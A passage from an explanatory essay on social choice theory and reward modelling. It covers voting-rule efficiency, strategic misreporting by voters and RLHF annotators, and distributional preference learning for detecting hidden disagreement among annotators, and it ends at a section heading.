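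In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) tested seven systems by simulation in random and spatial electorates. In the spatial electorates, voters and candidates are points drawn from normal distributions, and Merrill varied the number of dimensions, the correlations between them and the spread of the candidates. Borda count did well on average utility, plurality did badly, and approval voting and runoffs mostly came in between.

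Merrill also recorded how often each system elected the Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat every other in a two-way vote. The website Accurate Democracy reproduces the figures for five candidates and 1,000 voters. In random electorates, Borda count elected the Condorcet winner 85% of the time and plurality 60%. In spatial electorates where the candidates were half as spread out as the voters, Borda count did so 84% to 88% of the time and plurality only 21% to 42%. Majority support is a different standard from average utility, but in the random electorates the candidate with the highest utility was also the Condorcet winner 78% of the time.

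Boutilier and colleagues measured the loss as a ratio, as work on distortion does, but for typical populations. They generated 1,000 random electorates for each of several combinations of voters (50 or 100) and options (3 to 20). The best option's total utility exceeded the Borda winner's by well under 1% on average and never by more than 10%.

These figures make the rule look better than it is. When 100 voters have uniform random utilities, every option has an average utility close to 0.5, so even picking an option at random would lose only about 5% with three options and 9% with ten. Weber's measure avoids this problem by comparing each system with a random choice.

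The same paper includes a test on real ratings from a website where users rated jokes on a continuous scale from −10 to 10. The researchers took the eight jokes with the most ratings and formed 406 groups of 100 users who had rated all eight. They shifted the ratings to run from 0 to 20, treated them as utilities, and gave the voting rules only the rankings. Borda count's average loss was below 0.9%, and its worst loss was about 10%. A scoring rule fitted to ratings from other users did slightly worse than Borda count because it had adapted to chance patterns in a small sample.

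### Large electorates

In Weber's model, the errors do not vanish as the electorate grows. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2006), in *On the Justice of Voting Systems*, simulated nearly four million electorates for each size they studied, with three options and uniform utilities. The best scoring rule picked the option with the highest average utility about 75% of the time, whether there were a few voters or 100. More voters make the estimates more precise, but they bring the options' true averages closer together at the same rate.

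Real options usually differ by more than chance, and Pivato's theorems cover this case. The theorems allow any pattern of rankings, including a landslide. They assume that, given the rankings, each voter's utilities are drawn at random from a common distribution, arranged to match the voter's ranking, and multiplied by a number c for how much that voter cares about the decision. If the best option's lead in average utility does not shrink as the electorate grows, the probability that the right scoring rule selects it approaches 1.

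This follows from the law of large numbers. If thousands of voters rank an option second, their average utility for it will be close to the expected value for second place, so even large differences in how much they care don't bias the count. The theorem does require c to have the same expected value for every voter, whatever their ballot. Pivato (2014) reached a conclusion similar to the theorem's for every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists.

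### When one side cares more

The college-aid example violates this condition because students who vote for the grant information have 10 units at stake, while those who vote against it have only 1. Estimating an option's utility therefore requires knowing which option it is, as well as its position on the ballot.

With two options, the effect is easy to calculate. Let s be +1 for a voter who prefers the grant information and −1 for one who prefers to omit it, and let c be the size of that voter's utility gap. The average gain from showing the information is

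E[cs] = E[c]E[s] + Cov(c, s).

Average utility is E[c]E[s] plus the covariance between intensity, c, and position, s. Votes reveal E[s], and since E[c] is positive, E[c]E[s] always agrees with the majority. In this example, E[s] is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and E[c] is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so their product is −1.68. The covariance is +2.88, which brings average utility to +1.2.

If the users with 10 units at stake had split 80 to 20 against the information like everyone else, the covariance would be zero and the majority would be right by 1.68 units, despite the unequal stakes. When stakes differ between the two sides enough to make the majority wrong, a larger electorate makes the wrong answer more certain.

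The majority's choice has lower average utility than the minority's when the minority's preferences are stronger on average by a factor greater than the ratio of majority to minority votes. That ratio is 4 in the college-aid example but only about 1.22 for a 55 to 45 split, so in a close vote even a mild correlation between how strongly people feel and which option they prefer can make the result a poor guide to average utility.

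Fitting a better scoring rule to sampled utilities does not help in the college example, because every sensible scoring rule reduces to majority voting when there are two options. An analyst who knew the stakes could give ballots for the grant information ten times the weight of ballots against it, but that rule would treat the options differently, and voters might reasonably object.

### Evidence from ratings

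When survey respondents rate politicians, their ratings show both how they rank the politicians and how strong their preferences are. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, used 610 German surveys from 1977 to 2008, in which respondents rated politicians from −5 to 5. They treated the ratings as utilities and formed an election from every set of three politicians in each survey, 126,637 elections in all. Borda count elected the candidate with the highest total rating in 95.4% of them, and plurality did so in 90.3%. Picking one ballot at random and electing its first choice would have elected that candidate 51.8% of the time.

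The study did not measure the correlation between intensity and position, but another result gives an indirect test. The researchers rescaled each respondent's ratings so that the favourite scored 1, the least liked scored 0, and the third politician stayed at the same relative distance between them. This removes only the differences in how strongly respondents felt overall. The candidate with the highest total on the rescaled ratings was the right one in 95.5% of elections, hardly more than under Borda count.

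Most of Borda count's errors therefore seem to arise because some voters have stronger preferences than others. These differences can change the winner only if they favour some candidates over others. They evidently did, by chance or because one side cared more, but they changed the result in fewer than one election in twenty.

Green-Armytage and colleagues built 847 elections from American survey ratings of politicians between 1972 and 2008, and the voting rules that did well in Germany generally did well in these elections too. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, used the American ratings from 1972 to 1984. They found that approval voting and rules that elect Condorcet winners gave very similar average utility, and that plurality gave significantly less.

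There are reasons to discount this evidence. The German elections overlap heavily, since a single survey with 11 politicians yields 165 of them. The scale from −5 to 5 also limits how strong a preference respondents can express. Someone whose livelihood depends on the result can report a gap of at most 10 points, the same as an enthusiastic party supporter, and nobody knows whether that gap means the same to both.

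The surveys also cast doubt on the model behind the optimality theorem. Green-Armytage and colleagues object that independent, identical draws would give every candidate in a large plurality election almost the same share of the vote, which does not happen in real elections. In their simulations of voters and candidates on a single left-right line, every scoring rule did worse than rules that elect the Condorcet winner. Pivato acknowledges that data contradict the assumption of independence between voters, but expects the large-electorate results to hold if the correlations are not too strong.

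Turnout may correct part of the problem in elections. Pivato cites a 2012 result by Krishna and Morgan that majority voting maximises total utility when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, because people with weaker preferences stay at home. If every low-income student in the college example voted but only one in five high-income students did, the grant information would win with 56% of the vote. Paid annotators have much less reason to skip a question they don't care about.

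None of these surveys covers annotators, who also differ from voters in that they usually have nothing at stake when they compare two answers to someone else's question. For welfare, it matters whether annotators reject answers that some users badly need. This seems unlikely for matters of style, such as tone or length, where Borda count may well come close to average utility. It is much more likely for information about disability benefits or a rare illness, which most people never need. Ratings of jokes and famous politicians provide little evidence about such cases, because what was being rated was roughly equally relevant to everyone in those samples.

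## Why voters and annotators may misreport

The results so far assume that people answer sincerely, apart from random error. But people who care about the outcome can sometimes improve it by answering falsely, and then their ballots don't reveal even their own rankings. Social choice theorists call this manipulation or strategic voting. It differs from voting sincerely for reasons other than one's own good.

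### Burying a rival under Borda count

In an example from lecture slides by Shah and Micha, three voters rank four options. The first two rank them b-a-c-d, and the third ranks them a-b-c-d. Under the Borda count, a first place earns 3 points and a last place earns none.

| Third voter's ballot | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere: a-b-c-d | 7 | **8** | 3 | 0 |
| Strategic: a-c-d-b | **7** | 6 | 4 | 1 |

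The third voter makes a win by putting b last. This voter does prefer a to b, and misreports only by ranking c and d above b. An analyst who saw only the pooled comparisons would take this for ordinary disagreement about b. A standard reward model also ranks responses by Borda count, so an annotator could manipulate it in the same way.

The false ballot can raise average utility if the first two voters hardly distinguish between a and b while the third cares a great deal. But a voter who barely cares can misreport in the same way, and if many people do, the result may be one that nobody wants. Suppose there are two voters of each type, and all four rank the other type's favourite last. Then a and b get 6 points each and c wins with 8, although every voter prefers both a and b to c. Borda answered such criticism by saying that he intended his scheme only for honest men.

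### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that many voting rules can reward misreporting. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, lets voters submit any ranking, and has at least three possible winners. Under every such rule, either one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners, which makes the rule dictatorial, or a voter would gain by misreporting for some set of ballots, which makes it manipulable. The theorem doesn't show how often voters could gain this way.

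A rule that nobody can manipulate is called strategyproof. Under such a rule, a sincere ballot always elects the voter's favorite among the candidates they could make win, given the other ballots. Borda count is not strategyproof, as the example above shows. Given the first two ballots, the third voter can make either a or b win, but a sincere ballot elects b even though the voter prefers a.

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option one likes less can never help. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe another exception, which applies when the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Choosing the median voter's favourite is then strategyproof. Suppose five people want answers of 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400 words. If the person who wants 400 claims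 to want 10,000, the median stays at 150, while the mean rises from 200 to 2,120.

### Scores and chance

Asking voters for scores may reveal how strong their preferences are, but it does not solve the problem of misreporting, because Gibbard's original proof also covers ballots that are not rankings. If a procedure does not use chance, has at least three possible outcomes and has no dictator, some voter will have no ballot that is best whatever the others do.

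Suppose voters score each option from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. One voter's sincere scores are 10 for a, 6 for b and 0 for c. If the other voters give a, b and c totals of 50, 55 and 20, b beats a by 61 to 60 when the voter is sincere, but the voter can get a elected by giving b a 0. If the other totals are 40, 50 and 58, c wins when the voter is sincere, but the voter can prevent this by giving b a 10. The best score for b depends on how the others vote, and it isn't the sincere 6 in either case.

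With only two options, each voter's best ballot is an extreme one. In the college-aid example, suppose users rate the grant information from −10 to +10. Sincere ratings would average +1.2, so the company would show the information. But a high-income user who wants it left out does best to answer −10 instead of −1. If all high-income users do this, the average falls to −6, and the ratings lose the cardinal information they were meant to collect, leaving no more information than a majority vote would provide.

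Using chance helps only a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that turn ranked ballots into a probability for each option. One strategyproof rule draws a ballot at random and selects its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of rules that consider only one voter's ballot and rules that can select only one of two fixed options. With three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that never select an option everyone ranks below some other are those that draw a voter at random, perhaps with unequal chances, and select that voter's first choice. Gibbard considered all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

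### Exaggeration by annotators

Preference learning gives annotators similar incentives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) analyses a method that fits a separate reward model to each annotator and then maximises the average reward. In the paper's example, each response has two features, say warmth and detail. The first annotator values only warmth and the second only detail. Response a has half a unit of each, and response b has three quarters of a unit of warmth and no detail.

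If both annotators answer sincerely, *a* has a total utility of 1 and *b* has ¾, so the method selects *a*. If the first annotator instead answers as if they disliked detail as much as they like warmth, the estimated total for *a* falls to ½ and the method selects *b*. The first annotator's true utility rises from ½ to ¾, while the second's falls from ½ to 0. The same kind of lie can also succeed under a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator, because it makes the liar look badly off under *a*.

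In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can destroy almost all the achievable welfare. But this case is extreme, because the other annotators' preferences are so weak that one person who claims the strongest preference allowed outweighs all of them together.

Standard RLHF fits a single model to all annotators' pooled answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. In its setup, the trained model chooses between pairs of options like those in training, picking each option with the probability that its fitted scores imply. If annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise, each gains by answering as if all their preferences were stronger than they are.

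For example, an annotator who has β = 1, prefers a response by one unit and answers sincerely will pick it 73% of the time. Picking it every time raises its pooled win rate by 27 percentage points multiplied by the annotator's share of the answers. With 1,000 equal annotators, the increase is 0.027 percentage points. Exaggerating helps whatever the others answer, so the annotator doesn't need to know their answers. It is also hard to detect, because a more careful annotator would give the same answers.

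If annotators never make errors, they cannot exaggerate through their answers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is then strategyproof in their setting. This is consistent with the Borda example, where only the choice of a single winner matters. In their setting, the model must also choose between b and each of c and d, so the third voter's false answers would on balance lower that voter's own utility. Training a language model to produce only the highest-scoring response restores the incentive to bury a rival.

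### Learning from the median annotator

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median rule to reward models. Their method fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's comparisons to get that person's weight for every feature. It then takes the median weight for each feature and selects the policy that does best under these medians, using pessimistic estimates to allow for uncertainty in the data.

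The argument holds only if a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. An annotator who likes detail gains nothing by exaggerating, because a larger positive weight leaves the median on the same side of zero. Pretending to dislike detail could only lower the median, which might make the policy less detailed.

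Because the method estimates the weights, it is only approximately strategyproof. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most that anyone can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit. With k annotators, the paper's bound on the loss of average utility has one term proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k√(d/n). For the second term to vanish as k grows, n must grow faster than k². By contrast, Community Alignment, a real dataset of judgements on chatbot answers that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, has 2,387 annotators after filtering but only about 57 comparisons from each.

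The first term has a more serious problem. It is derived from a lemma that the median weight approaches the mean weight as the number of annotators grows, which is true for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. In the college-aid example, the median stays at −1 and the mean at +1.2 however many users take part. Because the method resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, it would follow the majority's preference and leave the information out.

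The paper proves that, without the assumption about independent features, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average utility. Suppose 1,000 annotators each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth 0.99. Every other response is worth 0 to them. A dictator, even one chosen at random, would pick their own favourite, which has an average utility of 0.001, while the shared second choice has an average utility of 0.99.

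### The price of strategyproof rules

Wojtowicz and colleagues identify two families of rules that are strategyproof when utilities are weighted sums of features. In voting by issues, people vote separately on each choice the model will face, and an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to pick it. Majority voting on each pair is one example. Nobody gains by voting against their own preference, because each choice has only two options and a vote on one pair cannot change the result on another. A random dictatorship follows the preferences of one person drawn at random. The developer can approximate its average effect with a single model that answers at random with suitable probabilities. The two families overlap and are not a complete list. Nobody has yet characterised every strategyproof rule for this kind of problem.

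A random dictatorship achieves almost none of the possible gain in welfare in the worst case, when a small group has a very strong preference and the large majority has a weak one in the opposite direction, as in the college-aid example. A random dictator would show the grant information 20% of the time, for an average utility of 0.24. Always showing it gives 1.2, tossing a coin gives 0.6, and majority voting, which would never show it, gives 0.

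The losses were smaller on four sets of real choices. The table gives each loss as a share of what the best model would gain over tossing a coin. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people who chose each of the two options.

| Choices about | Majority margin | Loss under a random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
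| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss grows as people become more divided, because a randomly drawn person is then more likely to disagree with the rest. The researchers inferred the utilities behind these figures from each participant's own choices, using a Bradley–Terry model, which cannot separate strong preferences from careful answers.

### How much influence a false answer has

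A single voter rarely has much to gain. Under Borda count with four options, moving a rival from second place to last lowers its score by two points, which matters only if the leaders are within two points of each other. The voter also has to know which rival is the threat. Conitzer and Walsh explain that someone who knows all the other ballots can easily work out how to manipulate Borda count, but few voters have this knowledge. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, the mathematician Donald Saari proved that Borda count minimises the likelihood that strategic voting will be useful. That likelihood depends on which ballots one expects.

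Paid annotators have even less reason to misreport. They usually see only the pairs they are asked to compare, contribute a tiny share of the data and have no stake in the answers, so misreports seem more likely to come from carelessness than from strategy.

Misreporting is more likely to change the result when people act together. If 500 out of 10,000 voters move the same rival from second place to last, the rival loses 1,000 points, enough to erase a lead of a tenth of a point per voter. Coordinating is easier in public feedback channels than in paid annotation, because people choose whether to take part and may be able to answer many times. Those who take part may also care most about the result. On a chatbot leaderboard, for instance, a company's supporters have an obvious motive to vote for its model.

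The theorems show that incentives to misreport exist, but not how often people act on them. Kleine Buening and colleagues give proofs but no data from annotators, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their four datasets as sincere.

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) points to voter suppression, disinformation and gerrymandering as common ways of biasing collective decisions, and argues that AI systems that follow a society's combined values could be abused in similar ways. A developer could count only people who already agree with it, or ask annotators loaded questions. A strategyproof rule does not prevent this, because every annotator may be answering sincerely.

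## Detecting hidden context by learning a distribution of utilities

A response that everyone finds mediocre can get the same fitted score as one that half the users love and half hate. To tell such cases apart, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL). It uses the same anonymous comparisons as a standard reward model but fits a distribution of utilities to each option instead of one number. An option whose utility depends heavily on hidden context should get a wide distribution. The general impossibility result still applies to DPL, so it is not guaranteed to recover average utility. It is meant to show developers when a score hides disagreement.

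### The normal version

In the simplest version, each option has a mean utility μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and its utilities follow a normal distribution. The predicted win rate of a over b is the probability that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds an independent draw from b's. The difference between the two draws is also normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance s(a)² + s(b)². When a person chooses a over b, the loss is therefore

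−log Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If every option had the same spread, this would be the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

Comparing an option with several others reveals the spread of its utility. Suppose option c has mean utility 0, option d has mean utility −3, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Win rate against c | Win rate against d |
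|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.45 | 1 | 62% | 99% |
| b | 1 | 3 | 62% | 90% |

Comparisons with c do not distinguish a from b. But b loses to the poor option d 10% of the time, and an option with a small spread that beats c 62% of the time would lose to d less often.

With only two options, there is no such pattern to use. In the college-aid example, the grant information wins 20% of the time, which determines only the ratio of the mean difference to the combined standard deviation, −0.84. A mean difference of −0.84 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits perfectly, and so does a difference of −8.4 with a standard deviation of 10. Both differences have the wrong sign, since the true difference in average utility is +1.2. The normal version always assigns the higher mean to whichever option it predicts will win more than half the time, because the mean of a normal distribution is also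 its median.

### The categorical version

The other version lists n evenly spaced utility levels, u₁ to uₙ, and fits a probability pᵢ(a) to each level for each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten levels between 0 and 1. When a person chooses a over b, the loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b) wᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if uᵢ is above uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if uᵢ is below uⱼ. If a has probability ½ at the lowest level and ½ at the highest, and b is certain to be in the middle, the predicted win rate is ½ and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

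This version can represent two opposed groups, which a normal distribution cannot. However, its loss depends only on the order of the levels, so any ten increasing numbers would predict the same choices. The even spacing is therefore a convention, and the means and variances calculated from it depend partly on that convention.

### The share of variance explained

To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted r², a statistic that is familiar from regression:

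r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²]).

The numerator of r² is the variance of the mean utilities across options. The denominator is that variance plus the average variance within an option. If the recorded features explained all the variance, r² would be 1. The remainder, 1 − r², is the share of variance that DPL attributes to hidden context.

That share is different from uncertainty due to scarce data. A company with only 50 comparisons may be unsure of an option's mean utility, and more comparisons would reduce that uncertainty. But if some users gain ten units from an option and others lose one, that spread remains however many comparisons the company collects. In practice the two can be hard to separate, because a network that has not yet learned to predict people's choices from the text can fit those choices better by widening its distributions.

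In the synthetic test described earlier, the options are numbers from 0 to 1, and a hidden coin toss affects only those from 0.8 upward. The toss leaves an option's mean utility unchanged but raises its standard deviation from zero to the size of the mean. Both versions of DPL gave narrow distributions below 0.8 and wide ones above it, so the widths showed which options the coin affected. Computed from the true utilities, r² is 0.34, because the coin accounts for about two thirds of the variance even though it affects only a fifth of the options.

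A wide distribution could come from lasting disagreement, erratic answers or indifference, and anonymous forced choices are not enough to distinguish them. Saravanan and colleagues add that even lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the task rather than different values.

### The 2023 study of helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on their relabelled version of HH-RLHF, in which the prompt does not indicate whether a label reflects helpfulness or harmlessness. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B on each kind of label separately and on both together.

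| Training labels | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the labels lowered r² in both versions, as expected if the annotator's instruction had become hidden context. The drop is more informative than the level of r², since the two versions give very different figures for the same data. Part of that gap may come from a term in the categorical loss, meant to stabilise training, that rewards wide distributions and so lowers r².

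They also tested whether the distributions could make a reward model safer. They collected 187 pairs of answers to adversarial prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful one. Their risk-averse rule scored each answer by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, so the answer's utility is below its score in only 1% of contexts. When the distribution is normal, this score is μ(a) − 2.33 s(a).

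| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, scored by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, scored by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

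The low quantile helped because harmful answers tended to be good by one standard and bad by the other, which widened their distributions. The normal version improved on the standard combined model by 9 of the 187 pairs, which is weak evidence, and the categorical version improved on it by 22, which is fairly convincing. Both DPL models did worse than the standard model when scored by their means, so the benefit came from penalising spread and not from better estimates of utility. A developer who knew which standard lay behind each label could train two reward models and combine them deliberately, but DPL is meant for cases where nobody recorded the standard.

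### Disagreement between real annotators

The researchers in that study built the disagreement into the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, instead used two datasets in which several people had judged the same pairs of responses. They found substantive disagreement about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, length played a part in 38% of cases from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. Factual errors and other defects in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%.

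They then trained reward models on each dataset and tested how well the models predicted individual annotators' choices and identified the pairs that sharply divided annotators. The detection score below is the probability that a model's measure of disagreement is higher for a divisive pair than for a pair annotators agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
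|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Normal DPL | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Modified normal version | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | 65.9% | – | 0.65 |

DPL detected disagreement slightly better than chance, but it lost about ten percentage points of accuracy. This is a poor result for a method meant to add information to a standard reward model.

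One likely reason is that DPL treats the utilities of the two responses as independent. Suppose users differ greatly over long answers, so that the utility of any long answer has a standard deviation of 5 across users, and everyone slightly prefers a long answer to the same answer with a typo. The correct version wins every comparison. But if its mean utility is only 0.1 higher, treating the utilities as independent gives a predicted win rate of 50.6%. To fit the data, the model has to shrink the spread relative to the difference in means, and the disagreement about length disappears from its output.

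Zhang and colleagues' modified version allows for correlation during training and assumes it is higher when more annotators call the pair a tie. It also uses graded answers. A difference in utility below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The researchers made both changes at once, so their results do not show which one restored the accuracy. The best detector in the table learned from five-point ratings of individual responses, without comparisons.

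### What comparisons leave undetermined, and two labels that fix it

A more basic limitation is that comparisons do not determine the origin or the joint scale of the distributions, even with unlimited data and a correct normal model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. As with Bradley–Terry scores, adding the same constant to every mean changes no predicted choice. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number also changes no predicted choice, because the number cancels in the fraction inside Φ. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 is thus indistinguishable from a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 10, if all other options change in proportion.

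For a single list of options, neither change affects r² or the order of the options by low quantile. But annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the constants could differ between prompts without changing any prediction. Raising every mean by 100 for half of the prompts would push r² close to 1, even though people disagreed as much as before. In a dataset with many prompts, r² therefore depends partly on which constants training happens to produce.

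The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to add two yes-or-no labels for each response. One records whether its utility reaches a lower threshold t₁ and the other whether it reaches a higher threshold t₂, much as a reviewer might sort answers into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching the two thresholds, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Under the normal model, μ − t₁ = s z₁ and μ − t₂ = s z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

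s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = t₁ + s z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that 90% of people put above the lower threshold and 30% put above the higher one has a mean utility of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.55. If only 60% put it above the lower threshold and still 30% above the higher, the mean falls to 0.33 and the standard deviation rises to 1.29. The training loss is the comparison loss plus a weighted penalty for mispredicting whether a response falls below, between or above the thresholds. The accuracy of the estimates depends mainly on the smaller of the two datasets, so extra comparisons cannot make up for a shortage of threshold labels.

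In simulations where the threshold labels came from the true utilities, this method recovered both means and spreads, while a normal model trained on comparisons alone did not. Fang and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, four datasets with several judgements per pair, and reported gains on all four. On RewardBench, a common test of reward models, those trained on MultiPref chose the better response 78% to 82% of the time with threshold labels, 73% without them and 72% under Bradley–Terry. Those trained on HelpSteer3 did so 80% to 84% of the time with threshold labels, and 79% both without them and under Bradley–Terry. The gains were smaller on a benchmark of human preferences, where threshold labels raised accuracy from 59.5% to about 61% for PersonalLLM, but two of the three versions trained on MultiPref scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below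 the 59.3% for Bradley–Terry.

The threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from people, so these results do not establish that the method measures how much people disagree. Such a judge's knowledge of which answers are good could by itself raise accuracy, but one judge's verdict on a response contains no information about how widely human opinions of it vary. Real threshold labels would have to come from many people who understand the thresholds in the same way. The procedure would then resemble a happiness survey with three answers, and Bond and Lang's objection to assuming normality would apply to it.

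The college-aid example shows how that assumption can fail. For any threshold between −1 and +10, exactly 20% of users would rate the grant information above it. Two thresholds in that range therefore give z₁ = z₂, and the formula for s divides by zero. Choosing other thresholds would not solve the problem, because no normal curve fits two widely separated groups of utilities.

### Distributions with several peaks

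In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the distribution has a fixed shape. Their reward model uses a method from image generators. It starts with a random number and removes noise in steps, guided by the prompt and response, until a reward is left. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 draws from a distribution that can have any number of peaks.

In HelpSteer2, several human annotators rated each response from 0 to 4. The helpfulness ratings fell into separate clusters for 28% of the responses, and 24% of the responses had both low and high ratings. Wang and colleagues compared the model's draws with these ratings using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of ratings would have to move to match another.

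| Prediction | Distance, helpfulness | Distance, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion reward model | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Same overall distribution for every response | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Single number for each response | 1.03 | 1.00 |

An error of 0.8 points on a scale of 0 to 4 is still large, though even a perfect model would not exactly match the few ratings each response received. For correctness, the diffusion model did slightly worse than the overall distribution on two other measures of distance. Its draws for helpfulness fell into separate regions for 38% of responses when human ratings differed by at most one point, 56% when they differed by two or more, and 63% when they included both low and high ratings. Separate regions were more common when raters disagreed, as they should be, but they appeared too often when raters agreed to be more than a crude sign of disagreement.

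The tested model learned from explicit ratings, so this evidence also doesn't show that comparisons can reveal several peaks. Wang and colleagues did train a version on comparisons, but they used artificial rewards with the same gap between winner and loser in every pair, so the gap contains no information about how strongly anyone preferred the winner. They did not test this version against human disagreement.

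### Whether to score by a low quantile

Once a developer has a distribution of utilities for each response, they still need a rule for choosing the best response. A low quantile is a natural choice when the hidden context is a standard that every response ought to meet. Great helpfulness should not make up for serious harm, and comparing responses by a low quantile prevents that even if nobody recorded which annotator applied which standard. Quantiles also have a technical advantage in the categorical version, because renumbering the levels without changing their order can change which option has the higher mean but not which has the higher quantile.

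The case for scoring by a low quantile is weaker when the hidden context is which person is judging. Taken literally, the 0.01 quantile lets slightly more than 1% of people block a response that everyone else values. If 2% of annotators strongly object to frank answers about contraception, a model that scored by this quantile would favour evasive answers for everyone. The 2023 study did not test such a small minority, because harmlessness labels made up about half of its combined data. With an accurate distribution, scoring by any quantile below the median would have penalised harmful responses. Many real disagreements concern length and format, so a strong penalty on spread could also produce the blandness that critics attribute to Borda count.

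Another defect of the normal version is that intense support widens a distribution as much as intense opposition does. In the college-aid example, the utility of the grant information has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so its normal 0.01 quantile is about −9, even though nobody loses more than one unit from seeing it. The quantile is so low because a fifth of the users need the information badly.

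Even with the exact distribution, the result depends on the absolute level of each group's utilities, which comparisons cannot reveal. The table shows two cases of the college-aid example. In the second, low-income students are ten units worse off under both options, so everyone's preferences, and their strength, are unchanged.

| Case and option | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average | 0.01 quantile |
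|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: show | −1 | +10 | 1.2 | −1 |
| Original: omit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowered: show | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Lowered: omit | 0 | −10 | −2 | −10 |

Showing the information is better by 1.2 units on average in both cases, but choosing by a low quantile means omitting it in the first case and showing it in the second. Like maximin, this rule protects whoever ends up worst off, so it requires comparing how well off different people are. The second case may well describe students who cannot pay for college more realistically, but the developer would have to learn that from another source.

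A milder penalty gives small groups less power, but the measured benefits are modest. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing the best of several responses, and accuracy rose by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. Fang and colleagues found that selecting by lower quantiles produced better responses, but another reward model judged their quality, so the result does not show that users with minority views were better off.

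A developer can also use the spread to decide which responses to examine more closely, instead of building it into the score. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that people inspect the responses for which DPL indicates strong effects of hidden context. When Wang and colleagues let their model abstain on the 30% of cases that its distributions left least certain, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points in tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. A person still has to decide the remaining cases, but can ask who objects to a response and why.

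## What additional data would reveal average utility

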